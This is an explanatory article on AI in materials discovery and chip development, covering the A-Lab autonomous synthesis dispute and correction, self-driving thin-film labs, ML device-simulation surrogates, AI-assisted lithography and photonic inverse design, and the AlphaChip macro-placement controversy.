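The difficulty at the A-Lab was reliable measurement. In November 2023 its team reported that the robots had made 41 of the 58 new compounds they attempted, in 17 days. The targets were crystals predicted by density functional theory (DFT) calculations to be thermodynamically stable or very nearly so.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A machine-learning model compares each target with compounds in 33,343 published procedures and proposes up to five recipes by analogy. A second model suggests the temperature. Robot arms weigh and mix the powders, load them into a furnace, grind the product and place it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program chooses new ingredients.

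This last program uses chemical rules instead of expected improvement. It assumes that powders react two at a time and avoids intermediate compounds so stable that little energy remains to form the target. For one calcium iron phosphate, a better route raised the yield by about 70 percent.

Every crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, which the laboratory uses to identify a product. In Rietveld refinement, a chemist or a program calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals should give, then adjusts the proportions and the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Different mixtures can give almost the same pattern, so a good match does not prove that the proposed mixture is correct. In the A-Lab, neural networks proposed the mixture and carried out the refinement.

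Robert Palgrave, the University College London chemist who also criticised GNoME, objected on X soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him, and they worked together on a full analysis, published as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. It covers 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concludes that none was new. When a preprint came out, Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's refinement was "very bad, very beginner, completely novice human level".

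Leeman and colleagues found that the software had misidentified most of the products. Often a known compound, or a mixture of several, fit the X-ray pattern better than the target did. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. The software identified a few products correctly, but they were already known. Leeman and colleagues also criticised it for looking for evidence that the target was present, whereas a chemist should first check whether known compounds could account for the pattern.

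Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, had already replied to Palgrave's posts in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. He had no doubt that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team later repeated the refinements by hand, which led to a formal correction, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, Dairaghi dates the correction to January 2026.

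| | Claim of 2023 | Correction of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57, after the removal of one compound that was in the training data |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36, with four more inconclusive |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Meaning of "novel" | Readers took it to mean new to science | New to the prediction platform |

Peer reviewers checked the new analysis. In each of the 36 cases, the team could fit the X-ray pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. According to the corrected article, many of the targets had the same composition as previously reported materials, or a closely related one.

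The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute. The team's analysis supports the claim that the A-Lab usually made some version of what it set out to make. Leeman and colleagues asked a different question, whether the products were new to science, and the team has given up its original claim of novelty. The two sides still disagree about disorder, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while its critics would often count the same powder as a compound that chemists already knew.

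Even with these limits, the A-Lab made about two of its targets a day. Its success depended more on repeated attempts than on clever planning. Only 30 percent of its 353 recipes produced their target, and 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes the software proposed by analogy with the literature. The other six came from the program that learned from failed attempts. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. The researchers obtained two more compounds by regrinding some of those samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which the robots had no procedure for doing.

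The machinery worked well, with a fault rate of about 3.9 percent over a year and a half. Most of the trouble came from interpreting the measurements, which is serious in a closed loop because a wrong reading also affects later experiments. The A-Lab records every reaction its software identifies, then skips recipes predicted to pass through the same intermediates. This can remove up to 80 percent of possible recipes for a compound. If the software has misidentified an intermediate, the lab may skip a recipe that would have worked, and nobody will notice.

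A better program could reduce such errors. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that software must be able to recognise elements that share a place, and that until it can, a knowledgeable person has to check the results. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab group has since published a method that passes ambiguous patterns to a human expert. At 21 samples a day, one person could probably keep up with the doubtful cases. A laboratory that handled hundreds of samples a day would have to rely more on the software or hire more crystallographers.

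### From powders to thin films

The main question about a powder is which compounds it contains. A film in a memory cell or transistor may be only a few nanometres thick, and two films with the same composition can behave quite differently if they differ in thickness, in missing or misplaced atoms, or at the surfaces where they touch neighbouring layers. Laboratories also grow films in a vacuum chamber, often one sample at a time, whereas they can heat many powder samples together in a furnace.

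Several groups have nevertheless automated much of the work. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes growing terbium iron oxide in a crystal form that exists only as thin films or nanoparticles. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy*, by Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues at NTT (2026), covers work on gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. Udovenko and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University chose a material more relevant to computing, a ferroelectric made of aluminium nitride with added scandium and boron.

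| | Liang and colleagues | Wakabayashi and colleagues | Udovenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings varied | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Films grown | 27 | 66 | 14 |
| Time per film | About 20 minutes | Not given | Typically several hours |
| Measurement that guided the search | Electron diffraction during growth | Absorption of light | Coercive field |
| Manual work in the loop | None | Loading wafers, carrying films to the optical instrument | Loading and removing samples |

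The project on terbium iron oxide had the fastest learning cycle. A mask exposed one narrow strip of the wafer after another, so the laboratory could grow many films without opening the chamber. During growth, a neural network analysed two or three diffraction images a second and tracked the spacing of the atoms. This let it detect an unwanted second crystal as it appeared, the kind of judgement that went wrong at the A-Lab. The search took about nine hours. The team then grew a new film with the best settings and confirmed its structure with X-rays and an electron microscope.

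Liang and colleagues describe the saving as more than 30-fold. They compare their 27 films with the about 1,000 a laboratory would need to try ten values of each setting in every combination. Few laboratories would grow that many films for this purpose. A chip company would want to know how long an experienced grower needs on the same machine, which the 30-fold figure does not measure.

NTT's result is easier to compare with earlier work. The team measured disorder in its films using the Urbach energy, which reflects how sharply a film begins to absorb light. Its 56th film reached 182 meV, while the previous best for gallium oxide also grown by sputtering was 280 meV. A repeat with the same settings gave 184 meV.

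The NTT researchers also extracted a simple rule from the 66 runs. Temperature matters most, and a grower can tune the settings largely one at a time before making a final joint adjustment of temperature and oxygen. An engineer with a different machine may find a rule like this more useful than a list of ideal settings. But the film was still far from a working device. When the team attached electrical contacts, the resistance was too high for the instrument to measure, at 10 billion ohms or more.

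The Penn State search tested four films made at random settings, then ten at settings the model chose. The lowest coercive field was 2.3 MV/cm, in a film with a high scandium content. The model suggested that more scandium would lower it further, but the team had capped the power for safety. If the field stayed the same in a film 10 nanometres thick, the film would switch at 2.3 volts, roughly three times the supply voltage of a modern logic chip. A memory would also need low leakage and long endurance, which the search did not optimise.

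Udovenko and colleagues adapted an existing chamber, which may matter more in the long run. They replaced hand-operated valves and knobs with electric ones and connected everything to a central computer. Many university laboratories have similar manual equipment and could copy this for a modest sum, though the growth would still take hours.

### AlphaFilm and the Genesis Mission

The US government is paying for work on the same family of materials through AlphaFilm, a project led by the software company Mat3ra with a grant of $750,000 for nine months. AlphaFilm is one of more than 300 projects in the first phase of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that connects supercomputers, AI systems and laboratories. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Trump administration announced it in November 2025, and the department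 announced the first phase in July 2026.

AlphaFilm focuses on ferroelectric nitrides such as aluminium scandium nitride, which could be used in memory and neuromorphic chips. The National Lab of the Rockies will deposit films whose thickness and composition vary across a single wafer, so one growth run yields many samples. The University of Tennessee will measure them with automated scanning probe microscopes, which examine a surface point by point with a fine tip. Mat3ra is building a surrogate model, a neural network that reproduces the results of a slow physical simulation with much less computation, and AI agents will use it to decide what to try next.

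Mat3ra wants to accelerate discovery "by up to 30x". Martynenko (2026), in *HPCWire covers Mat3ra AlphaFilm*, a post on the company's own site, describes this as an aim and reports no measurements. Martynenko also describes cutting a cycle of weeks or months to days or hours, and going from a month to a day would be a factor of about 30. The target covers only the search for a good film. The plan is sensible, since a wafer with many compositions avoids the need to grow one film at a time. Mat3ra is applying for a second grant to continue.

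### Commercial laboratories

Private investors have put far more money into self-driving laboratories than AlphaFilm has received. Radical AI, a New York company founded in 2024, raised $55 million in July 2025 and reportedly another $60 million later. Its chief science officer is Ceder, of the A-Lab. Lila Sciences, near Boston, raised $115 million in October 2025 at a valuation of more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters. In December 2026 Amazon said it would spend up to $100 million on work in Lila's laboratories. Periodic Labs, which prominent AI researchers founded in 2025, is also building self-driving laboratories.

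Their published results are much more limited. Radical AI can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia, but that figure doesn't count discoveries. Its robots make every sample, but people still help with the strength tests, and scientists guide the image analysis. Lila impressed Amazon's staff with a trial, but neither company has disclosed the results. Neither article names a product that uses a new material from any of the three companies.

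Claims about speed in this field also need checking at their source. Rock-Torcivia repeats an estimate from the firm Cypris R&D Intelligence that researchers using AI discover 44 percent more materials, which is the same figure the discredited MIT preprint gave.

One of Amazon's four projects concerns computing hardware and will look for the tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. The other three deal with fuels, packaging and cooling for data centres. Amazon will own whatever the programme discovers, and Lila has promised not to share what it learns with other customers, so outsiders may have little to judge the work by until a product goes on sale.

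Radical AI hopes eventually to manufacture the materials it discovers, and its chief executive, Joseph Krause, talks of connecting discovery and manufacturing within weeks. In January 2026 the company had not started on manufacturing. Krause told Rock-Torcivia that processing and manufacturing are always the biggest bottleneck in materials science because the know-how takes a long time to build.

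## Simulating devices and processes with AI

Simulation lets engineers reject a poor design before they spend weeks or months making and measuring a wafer. But accurate simulations are slow too, so researchers train neural networks as faster surrogates. The time this saves on a new kind of device depends on whether the surrogate stays accurate for devices unlike those in its training data.

Engineers simulate at several levels, and the results of one level often supply the inputs of the next.

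| Level | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | The element and position of each atom | The energy, and the force on each atom |
| Electrons in a very small device | The atoms' positions and the voltage | The current |
| A whole transistor | Its shape, materials, added impurities and voltages | The electric potential and charge at every point, and from these the current |
| A circuit | The voltages on each device | Currents and charges, from simplified equations |
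| Printing | The pattern wanted on the wafer | A mask that should print it |

### Atoms

Researchers use molecular dynamics to follow the atoms as a film grows or a memory cell switches. The program calculates the force on each atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Density functional theory (DFT), which researchers also use to screen candidate materials, gives accurate forces, but its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

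A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts energy and forces directly from the atoms' positions. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and its accuracy is close to that of the calculations in its training data, according to *ILMlip* (2026). Universal potentials, such as those in *UMA* (2025), are meant to cover molecules, catalysts and solid materials with a single network, so users don't have to train their own.

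Simulations with these potentials are still slow compared with a working device. In *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), one simulated 10,000 silicon atoms on a single GPU at about 0.36 nanoseconds a day. A fast memory cell can switch in about a nanosecond, which would take nearly three days to simulate at that rate. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) reports a potential that runs about a hundred times faster than an established family of models and approaches their accuracy. On 1,024 GPUs it handled 2 billion atoms, which in silicon would fill a cube about a third of a micrometre wide.

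With a hundredfold gain, simulating the nanosecond would take less than an hour. That would be very useful for understanding how a cell switches, but it would not replace an endurance test. At a nanosecond per cycle, imec's hafnium oxide capacitors could complete ten trillion cycles in about three hours, while simulating those cycles would take hundreds of millions of years.

AI agents may also reduce the time experts spend preparing simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carry out complex simulations from start to finish. Some other recent gains involve little AI. NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, runs chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average, using software that performs conventional calculations on GPUs.

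### Electrons in a single device

In a device a few nanometres long, electrons behave like waves and can tunnel through barriers. The standard way to calculate the current combines DFT with Green's functions, which describe how electrons travel from one contact to the other. The program has to repeat the calculation until the charge and the electric potential are consistent with each other. With a voltage across the device, this can take ten times as much computation as without one.

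In *Deep Learning Accelerated First-Principles Quantum Transport Simulations at Nonequilibrium State*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2025) replaced the repeated calculation with two neural networks. One predicts the Hamiltonian, a matrix that describes the electrons' energies and how they move between atoms. The other predicts how a voltage changes the Hamiltonian, and a conventional program then calculates the current. Because electrons respond mainly to nearby atoms, a network trained on small pieces of a material can handle a larger device if the atoms have similar surroundings.

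One test device was a graphene strip of 422 atoms with a hole 0.8 nanometres wide, a defect missing from the training data. Another was a silicon diode of 384 atoms whose current falls as the voltage rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 volts. In both cases the predicted currents closely matched those from the full calculation. Tang and colleagues claim that their method reduces computation by "orders of magnitude", but they measured a nearly fourfold reduction for the step that adds the voltage. The advantage should grow with device size, because the computation needed for the first network rises almost in proportion to the number of atoms.

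The comparison was only with other simulations. *Acceleration of Atomistic NEGF* (2026) points out that most simulations of this kind leave out the collisions of electrons with each other and with vibrating atoms. A surrogate trained on such simulations leaves out those collisions too.

For larger transistors, engineers use technology computer-aided design (TCAD). It models how charge drifts in an electric field and spreads out from crowded regions, solving the equations at thousands of points on a three-dimensional mesh. *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration* (Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes a surrogate for gallium nitride transistors that could supply power to processors. Current in these transistors flows through a row of thin fins. The researchers trained the surrogate on 200 simulated designs with one to five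 fins, then tested it on 39 others with up to eight fins.

They also trained the network to respect a law of physics. In a steady state, as much current must leave each point inside the device as enters it, so training minimises

L = L_data + λ L_current

where L_data is the error against the TCAD results, L_current measures how far the predictions break this rule, and λ sets how much the rule counts. A version without the second term was more accurate on familiar sizes but much worse on larger ones:

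| Median error in maximum current | 1–5 fins (as in training) | 6 fins | 8 fins (one device) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the physics term | 14% | 38% | 4% |
| Without it | 7% | 53% | about 300% |

The 4 percent may be luck, since it comes from a single device.

The full solver takes about 19 minutes for a two-fin device and more than seven and a half hours for one with 38 fins. The surrogate takes 65 milliseconds for the first and 1.7 seconds for the second. Popryho and colleagues report a speed-up of 16,000 to 41,000 times, but this excludes generating the mesh, which takes about 30 seconds per design. Including it reduces the speed-up for a two-fin device to about 40 times. Errors in the current are also reported only for devices with up to eight fins, far smaller than those that take the solver longest. At 38 fins, the errors in the underlying voltages were 2 to 12 times as large as in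 the training range.

The surrogate's predicted current may be 14 percent off, which is too inaccurate for a chip designer to rely on, but it ranks designs well. With only about 25 training designs, it put new devices of familiar sizes in almost the same order as TCAD. An engineer could use it to discard most of a long list of designs and run the full simulation on the rest. This saves time only if the list is long, because the 200 training simulations took 20 to 60 minutes each and the five networks took about eight hours each to train.

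### Compact models for circuits

Even TCAD is too slow for a circuit with thousands of transistors, so circuit designers use compact models, which are sets of equations that give a device's current almost instantly. These are the device models in a process design kit. Fitting them is slow. An engineer adjusts parameters, such as how easily electrons move through the material, until the calculated curves match the measured ones, which usually takes many rounds even for an expert.

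Bennett, Uslu and colleagues at Stanford (2025), in *Deep Learning to Automate Parameter Extraction and Model Fitting of Two-Dimensional Transistors*, trained a neural network to do the fitting in one step, taking a transistor's measured curves and returning the parameters. They fitted eight parameters of a TCAD model for transistors with a single layer of tungsten disulfide, a material that might replace silicon in very small transistors. In a separate test on simulated gallium nitride transistors, they fitted a compact model with up to 35 parameters.

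Earlier projects of this kind used 20,000 to 1,000,000 simulated devices. That is easy for silicon, whose compact models produce hundreds or thousands of curves a second. For a new device that needs an hour of quantum-transport simulation per curve, even 20,000 would take about a month on 32 processor cores. Bennett and colleagues needed only about 500, which would take roughly a day on the same cores. They trained a second network on those 500 to imitate the simulator, and it generated 100,000 more examples in less than 30 seconds.

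The final test used 51 real transistors from three chips. The researchers ran TCAD with the predicted parameters and compared the results with the measured curves. The median R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.990. But the real devices had the same layout as the simulated ones. For a different channel length or insulator thickness, the team would have to run new simulations and retrain the network.

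Bennett and colleagues also warn that a close fit doesn't prove the parameters are right, because different combinations can produce almost the same curve. They checked this on simulated devices, whose true values they knew. The median error was 2.6 percent of the allowed range for the electrons' mobility, but 11 percent for the density of one kind of defect. A circuit designer may not mind such errors, but they would matter to someone trying to improve the material, because a wrong parameter could send the next experiments in the wrong direction.

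A neural network could also serve as the compact model itself. *PRISM-UDE* (2026) describes earlier networks that stay within 1 percent of the reference data inside their training range but fail badly outside it. A standard circuit simulator also cannot read a neural network without modification, so *PRISM-UDE* looks for an ordinary formula instead.

### Printing the pattern

The smallest features on a chip are so close in size to the wavelength of the light that prints them that a mask with the exact pattern wanted would print rounded corners and shortened lines. Software compensates by distorting the pattern on the mask. It simulates the printed result, measures the errors, shifts the edges of the mask's shapes, checks that the mask can still be made, and repeats. In 2024 NVIDIA estimated that the masks for one chip could take 30 million or more hours of processor time.

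Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, a joint project of NVIDIA and imec, report a 57-fold speed-up on 25 test layouts. Most of it comes from moving the work to GPUs, which made the software 34 times faster. AI added a factor of 1.7. Speeding up the image simulation alone would have achieved little, because of Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

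Here p is the share of the running time that is sped up, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. Image simulation often takes about half the running time. With p = 0.5, even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed, so the team had to speed up nearly every other step as well.

The neural network predicts the finished mask, and the usual software starts from this prediction, so it needs half as many rounds. A bad prediction wastes some time, but the physical simulation still corrects the mask, so the result is as accurate as before. *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2026) used a similar combination and made mask design two to three times faster on academic benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than those of the TCAD surrogate, but a factory can use the masks without trusting a neural network.

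Imec also printed wafers with the new masks. The depth of focus, which is how far the wafer can be out of focus and still print correctly, rose from 59 to 80 nanometres. The improvement came from correcting each mask for several focus settings, whereas the older software corrected only for perfect focus because anything more would have taken too long. The extra correction reduced the full system's speedup over the old one from 57 times to 24 times.

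NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and its figures compare running times. It estimates that the 57-fold speed-up makes each layer only 5.7 times cheaper to process. In its announcement about TSMC, NVIDIA cites an improvement of 20 to 50 percent in cost effectiveness or cycle time, which is probably a better guide to what a factory gains. Most of this benefit goes to existing technology, because the most advanced digital chips need the most mask correction. A new device often starts on an older production line with larger features, where the mask calculations are a smaller part of the wait. The factory still has to make the masks and process the wafers.

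### Inverse design

Mask software works backwards from the desired result, and inverse design does the same for a whole device. An engineer specifies what the device should do, and a program searches for a structure that does it.

Take a photonic component that should send light of one wavelength to a particular output. The program divides a patch of the chip into, say, 10,000 cells, each of which can be silicon or glass. Let F be the share of the light that arrives at the right output. To find out how each cell affects F by changing one at a time, the program would need 10,001 simulations. The adjoint method needs only two. In the first, light enters at the input. In the second, light travels backwards from the wanted output. The effect of each cell is then proportional to the product of the two light fields at that point:

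∂F/∂ε ∝ Re(E · E_adj)

Here ε describes how strongly the material in the cell slows light, and E and E_adj are the fields from the two simulations. The program changes all the cells slightly to increase F, simulates again, and repeats until F stops improving. This method doesn't need a neural network, though training one uses the same mathematics.

The resulting shapes are irregular, with details smaller than the wavelength, and an engineer would be unlikely to think of them. They are also hard to make. According to *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026), small printing or etching errors in a sensitive spot can ruin a component's performance.

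*Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) gives both simulated and measured losses for a component at two wavelengths:

| Wavelength | Simulated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 nanometres | 0.81 decibels (17% of the light) | 0.60 decibels (13%) |
| 1,310 nanometres | 0.34 decibels (8%) | 2.91 decibels (49%) |

At the first wavelength, the real component was slightly better than predicted. At the second, 1,310 nanometres, it lost about half the light instead of the predicted twelfth. The difference would matter a great deal in a photonic processor, where light passes through many components. After ten components, about 0.1 percent of the light would remain with the measured loss, compared with 46 percent with the simulated loss.

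The simulation was better at predicting where errors would matter most. When the researchers made copies with deliberate changes in different regions, changes to the regions that the simulation had marked as sensitive caused the largest losses. A factory could use a map of these regions to decide which details to check.

Other groups have tried to design components that still perform well once manufactured. In *Seeded Topology Optimization for Commercial Foundry Integrated Photonics*, Hiesener, Kaylor and colleagues (2025) started from a conventional design and kept the optimisation within a commercial factory's rules. For a component that changes the shape of a light beam, this reduced the measured loss from 1.37 to 0.64 decibels and narrowed the gap between simulation and measurement. *Inverse-designed photonic interfaces beyond eigenmode expansion limits* (2026) reports fibre-to-chip connectors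 that lose 3 to 3.5 decibels, or about half the light, at each end. They clearly outperform a plain waveguide, but their measured performance still differed from the simulations.

### Devices without precedent

The successful tests on unfamiliar devices mostly involved new arrangements of familiar parts. The network tested on a graphene strip with a hole had other graphene defects in its training data, and a transistor with six fins repeats the structure of one with five. Networks may need further training to handle new materials. Popryho and colleagues' network recognises only the five materials in its training data, so the team would have to adapt it to handle a sixth. When Tang and colleagues applied a network trained only on perfect crystals to crystals with defects or impurities, its errors were about six to twelve times larger than after further training on such crystals.

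Measurements of new devices are also scarce. A silicon production line makes enormous numbers of nearly identical transistors, whereas the Stanford group had 51 from three chips. Researchers therefore have to train surrogates mostly on simulations, and the surrogates repeat any mistakes in the simulator. With enough adjustable parameters, a simulator with the wrong physics can still fit the measured curves.

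The simulations also often omit defects and random variation, which can determine whether a new device is usable. This is partly why engineers can't yet simulate yield in advance. Many new devices also lack a process design kit, so circuit designers don't have even a basic model of how the devices vary.

Makers of ordinary silicon chips have far more data and much better-tested simulators than developers of new kinds of hardware. So for now, AI simulation probably helps the chipmakers more, which raises the standard that a new device has to beat.

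### Getting by with few measurements

Researchers can reduce the need for measured data in several ways, one of which is to simulate more of the flaws and variation found in real materials and devices. Tang and colleagues achieved their reduction in errors by adding simulated defects and impurities to the training data, and the network became only slightly less accurate on perfect crystals. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) describes training a network on 50 simulated transistors, with random mechanical stress representing the unknown variation in an experiment.

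Active learning makes better use of slow simulations. Popryho and colleagues began with 147 random designs. They used five separately trained networks to predict the results for further candidates, and ran full simulations mainly where the predictions differed. Of the 53 designs added this way, 64 percent had three or more fins, compared with 10 percent of the original set. Researchers could use the same approach to choose which devices to make and measure, much as self-driving laboratories are used to select the next film.

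To simulate atoms, it may be enough to fine-tune a universal potential on a few calculations for the material in question. *ILMlip* found that models of quite different sizes reached nearly the same error after such fine-tuning. A laboratory could then use a small, fast model without losing much accuracy. But the calculations used for fine-tuning are also simulations, so they can't correct an error in the underlying theory.

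Researchers can also optimise the physical device directly. In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design* (2026), researchers did this with a photonic device, tracking its performance by recording the light that came out. This avoids the gap between simulation and reality, at least for that device. Their loss figures are only lower bounds because they did not measure absolute input and output power.

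The Stanford result is the best evidence that a surrogate can work with little measured data, because the network learned from simulations alone and then fitted real transistors. But the researchers already had a reasonable model of how those transistors work. Hafnium oxide was a harder case because researchers first had to discover what a simulator of the material should contain. A surrogate could therefore have done little to shorten NaMLab's years of characterisation.

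## Chip layout and the AlphaChip dispute

Once circuit designers have a usable model of a device, they can start laying out a chip. They do this on computers, so AI could speed it up without anyone having to wait for a factory. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program, later named AlphaChip, could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours, a job that took human experts months. Other chip-design specialists have contested the claim ever since, and their tests show in unusual detail what AI adds at this stage.

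### Where the large blocks go

Layout starts from a netlist, a list of a circuit's components and the connections between them. Most components are small logic gates called standard cells. The rest are much larger components called macros, most of which are memories. Engineers divide a big chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the dispute have used as a test, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells.

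Macro placement means finding a position for every macro so that none overlap and the standard cells fit well around them. There are about 10³⁹⁵ ways to put 133 macros into separate squares on a grid of 1,000 squares. *MaskPlace* (Lai, Mu and Luo, 2022) gives the number of possibilities for chip placement in general as ten to the power of a few thousand.

Engineers also can't judge a placement until conventional software has placed the standard cells and routed the wires, and they can check whether some signals arrive too late. The aims conflict too, since packing the macros closely shortens the wires but leaves less room to route them.

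A bad placement can make a chip's layout much worse. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of equal size in finished layouts. Total wire length rose by 16 percent in Ariane and by 34 percent in BlackParrot, a larger processor with four cores. The software could not complete the layout of MemPool, which is larger still.

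Programs placed macros long before AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with a complete layout and tries random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, but accepts worse layouts less often as it goes on. RePlAce, an academic program, treats the components as electric charges that push each other apart. A commercial program from the design-software company Cadence places macros and standard cells at the same time.

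### Placement as a game

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned macro placement into a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It has three elements:

- The state is the netlist, the positions of the macros placed so far, and the macro that comes next.
- The action is the choice of a grid square for that macro.
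- The reward is a score for the whole layout, which the program receives after placing the last macro.

A neural network reads the netlist and chooses the actions. To score a layout quickly, the software groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters and positions them with a simple method that pulls connected parts together. After training, a conventional commercial tool places the individual standard cells and routes the wires.

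The reward is the negative of a weighted sum:

R = −(W + γD + λC)

W is the estimated wirelength, D is the density of the fullest tenth of the grid squares, and C is the congestion, or crowding of wires, in the worst 5 percent. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count.

To see how this works, take a canvas 10 units wide and 10 high, with two connections. The first links points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (3, 1). The smallest rectangle around them is 3 wide and 5 high, so the program estimates 8 units of wire. Say the second connection needs 4. The program divides both by the width plus the height of the canvas, which gives 0.4 and 0.2, and takes the average, so W is 0.3. If D is 0.6, C is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, then

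R = −(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = −1.0.

Moving the macros closer together might reduce W to 0.2 but raise D to 0.8 and C to 1.0. The reward would be −1.1, so the program would learn to prefer the first layout. With weights of 0.01, the second layout would score higher, at about −0.22 compared with −0.31. The *Nature* paper gave weights of 0.01, while Google engineers later advised Cheng and Kahng's group to use 0.5. The formula does not directly measure power or whether signals arrive on time.

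AlphaChip can also train on other blocks before it starts on a new one. For the main results in *Nature*, Google's researchers pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from the company's TPU accelerators. They reported that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained one produced in six.

### The first independent test

The *Nature* paper claimed that its method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on every key measure, including power, performance and area. It gave results for five TPU blocks. Google published code in January 2022 but did not release the TPU blocks.

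Kahng, of the University of California, San Diego, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary on it, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). He also helped develop RePlAce, which the paper claimed its method outperformed. His group spent about a year rebuilding the missing parts of the code, with help from Google engineers, and tested the method on Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in two manufacturing technologies.

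Simulated annealing achieved a better reward than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, while Google's method had better timing in four. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs, by the measures used in *Nature*. Cadence's program needed less wire than Google's in all six cases. Cheng and colleagues also ran 17 older public benchmarks, and simulated annealing got the better reward every time. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reported a calculation by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has tracked such results for more than twenty years, that Google's method needed 35 percent more wire than RePlAce on average.

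In November 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined these results with an unpublished internal Google study in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He concluded that the method was slower than existing software and produced worse layouts. Simulated annealing also did better in the Google study, which used the company's own TPU blocks. Markov criticised the *Nature* paper for leaving out important details, including the use of a commercial tool's initial placement to group the standard cells. He also repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a former Google researcher.

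### The reply from AlphaChip's authors

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny any misconduct. They cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the former employee said he had no evidence of fraud. *Nature* investigated the AlphaChip paper, and in September 2024 it removed a warning note and published an addendum by the authors. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also say a Google committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

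Goldie and colleagues' main technical objection is that the San Diego group did not test the published method. They say the group left out pre-training, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. They compare leaving out pre-training to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had not been trained on any games.

The point about pre-training was fair, but the San Diego group could hardly have reproduced Google's pre-training in 2023. Google had not released the 20 TPU blocks or a pre-trained network, and it had stated in its instructions for the public code that training from scratch gave comparable or better results. In August 2024 Google released a pre-trained network, and the group repeated its tests. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* reports the results. The paper first appeared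 in 2023, and its late-2025 version passed peer review.

| | *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Rounds of training | Until results levelled off, by the authors' account | 200 | Usually 400 |
| Manufacturing technology | 7 nanometres or below | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

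The updated test still used less hardware than Google did. Cheng and colleagues cite Google's own publications to argue that this makes training slower but not worse. Their run on Google's public version of Ariane supports this argument, since its reward was slightly better than the one Google published.

### The updated results

The new test covered nine cases, with three designs in three technologies. Simulated annealing had the best reward in six, pre-trained AlphaChip in two and untrained AlphaChip in one. Simulated annealing also needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, while AlphaChip had better timing in a slim majority. The results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres show how much the methods can differ:

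| Method | Reward | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Time to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | −0.97 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | −0.88 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
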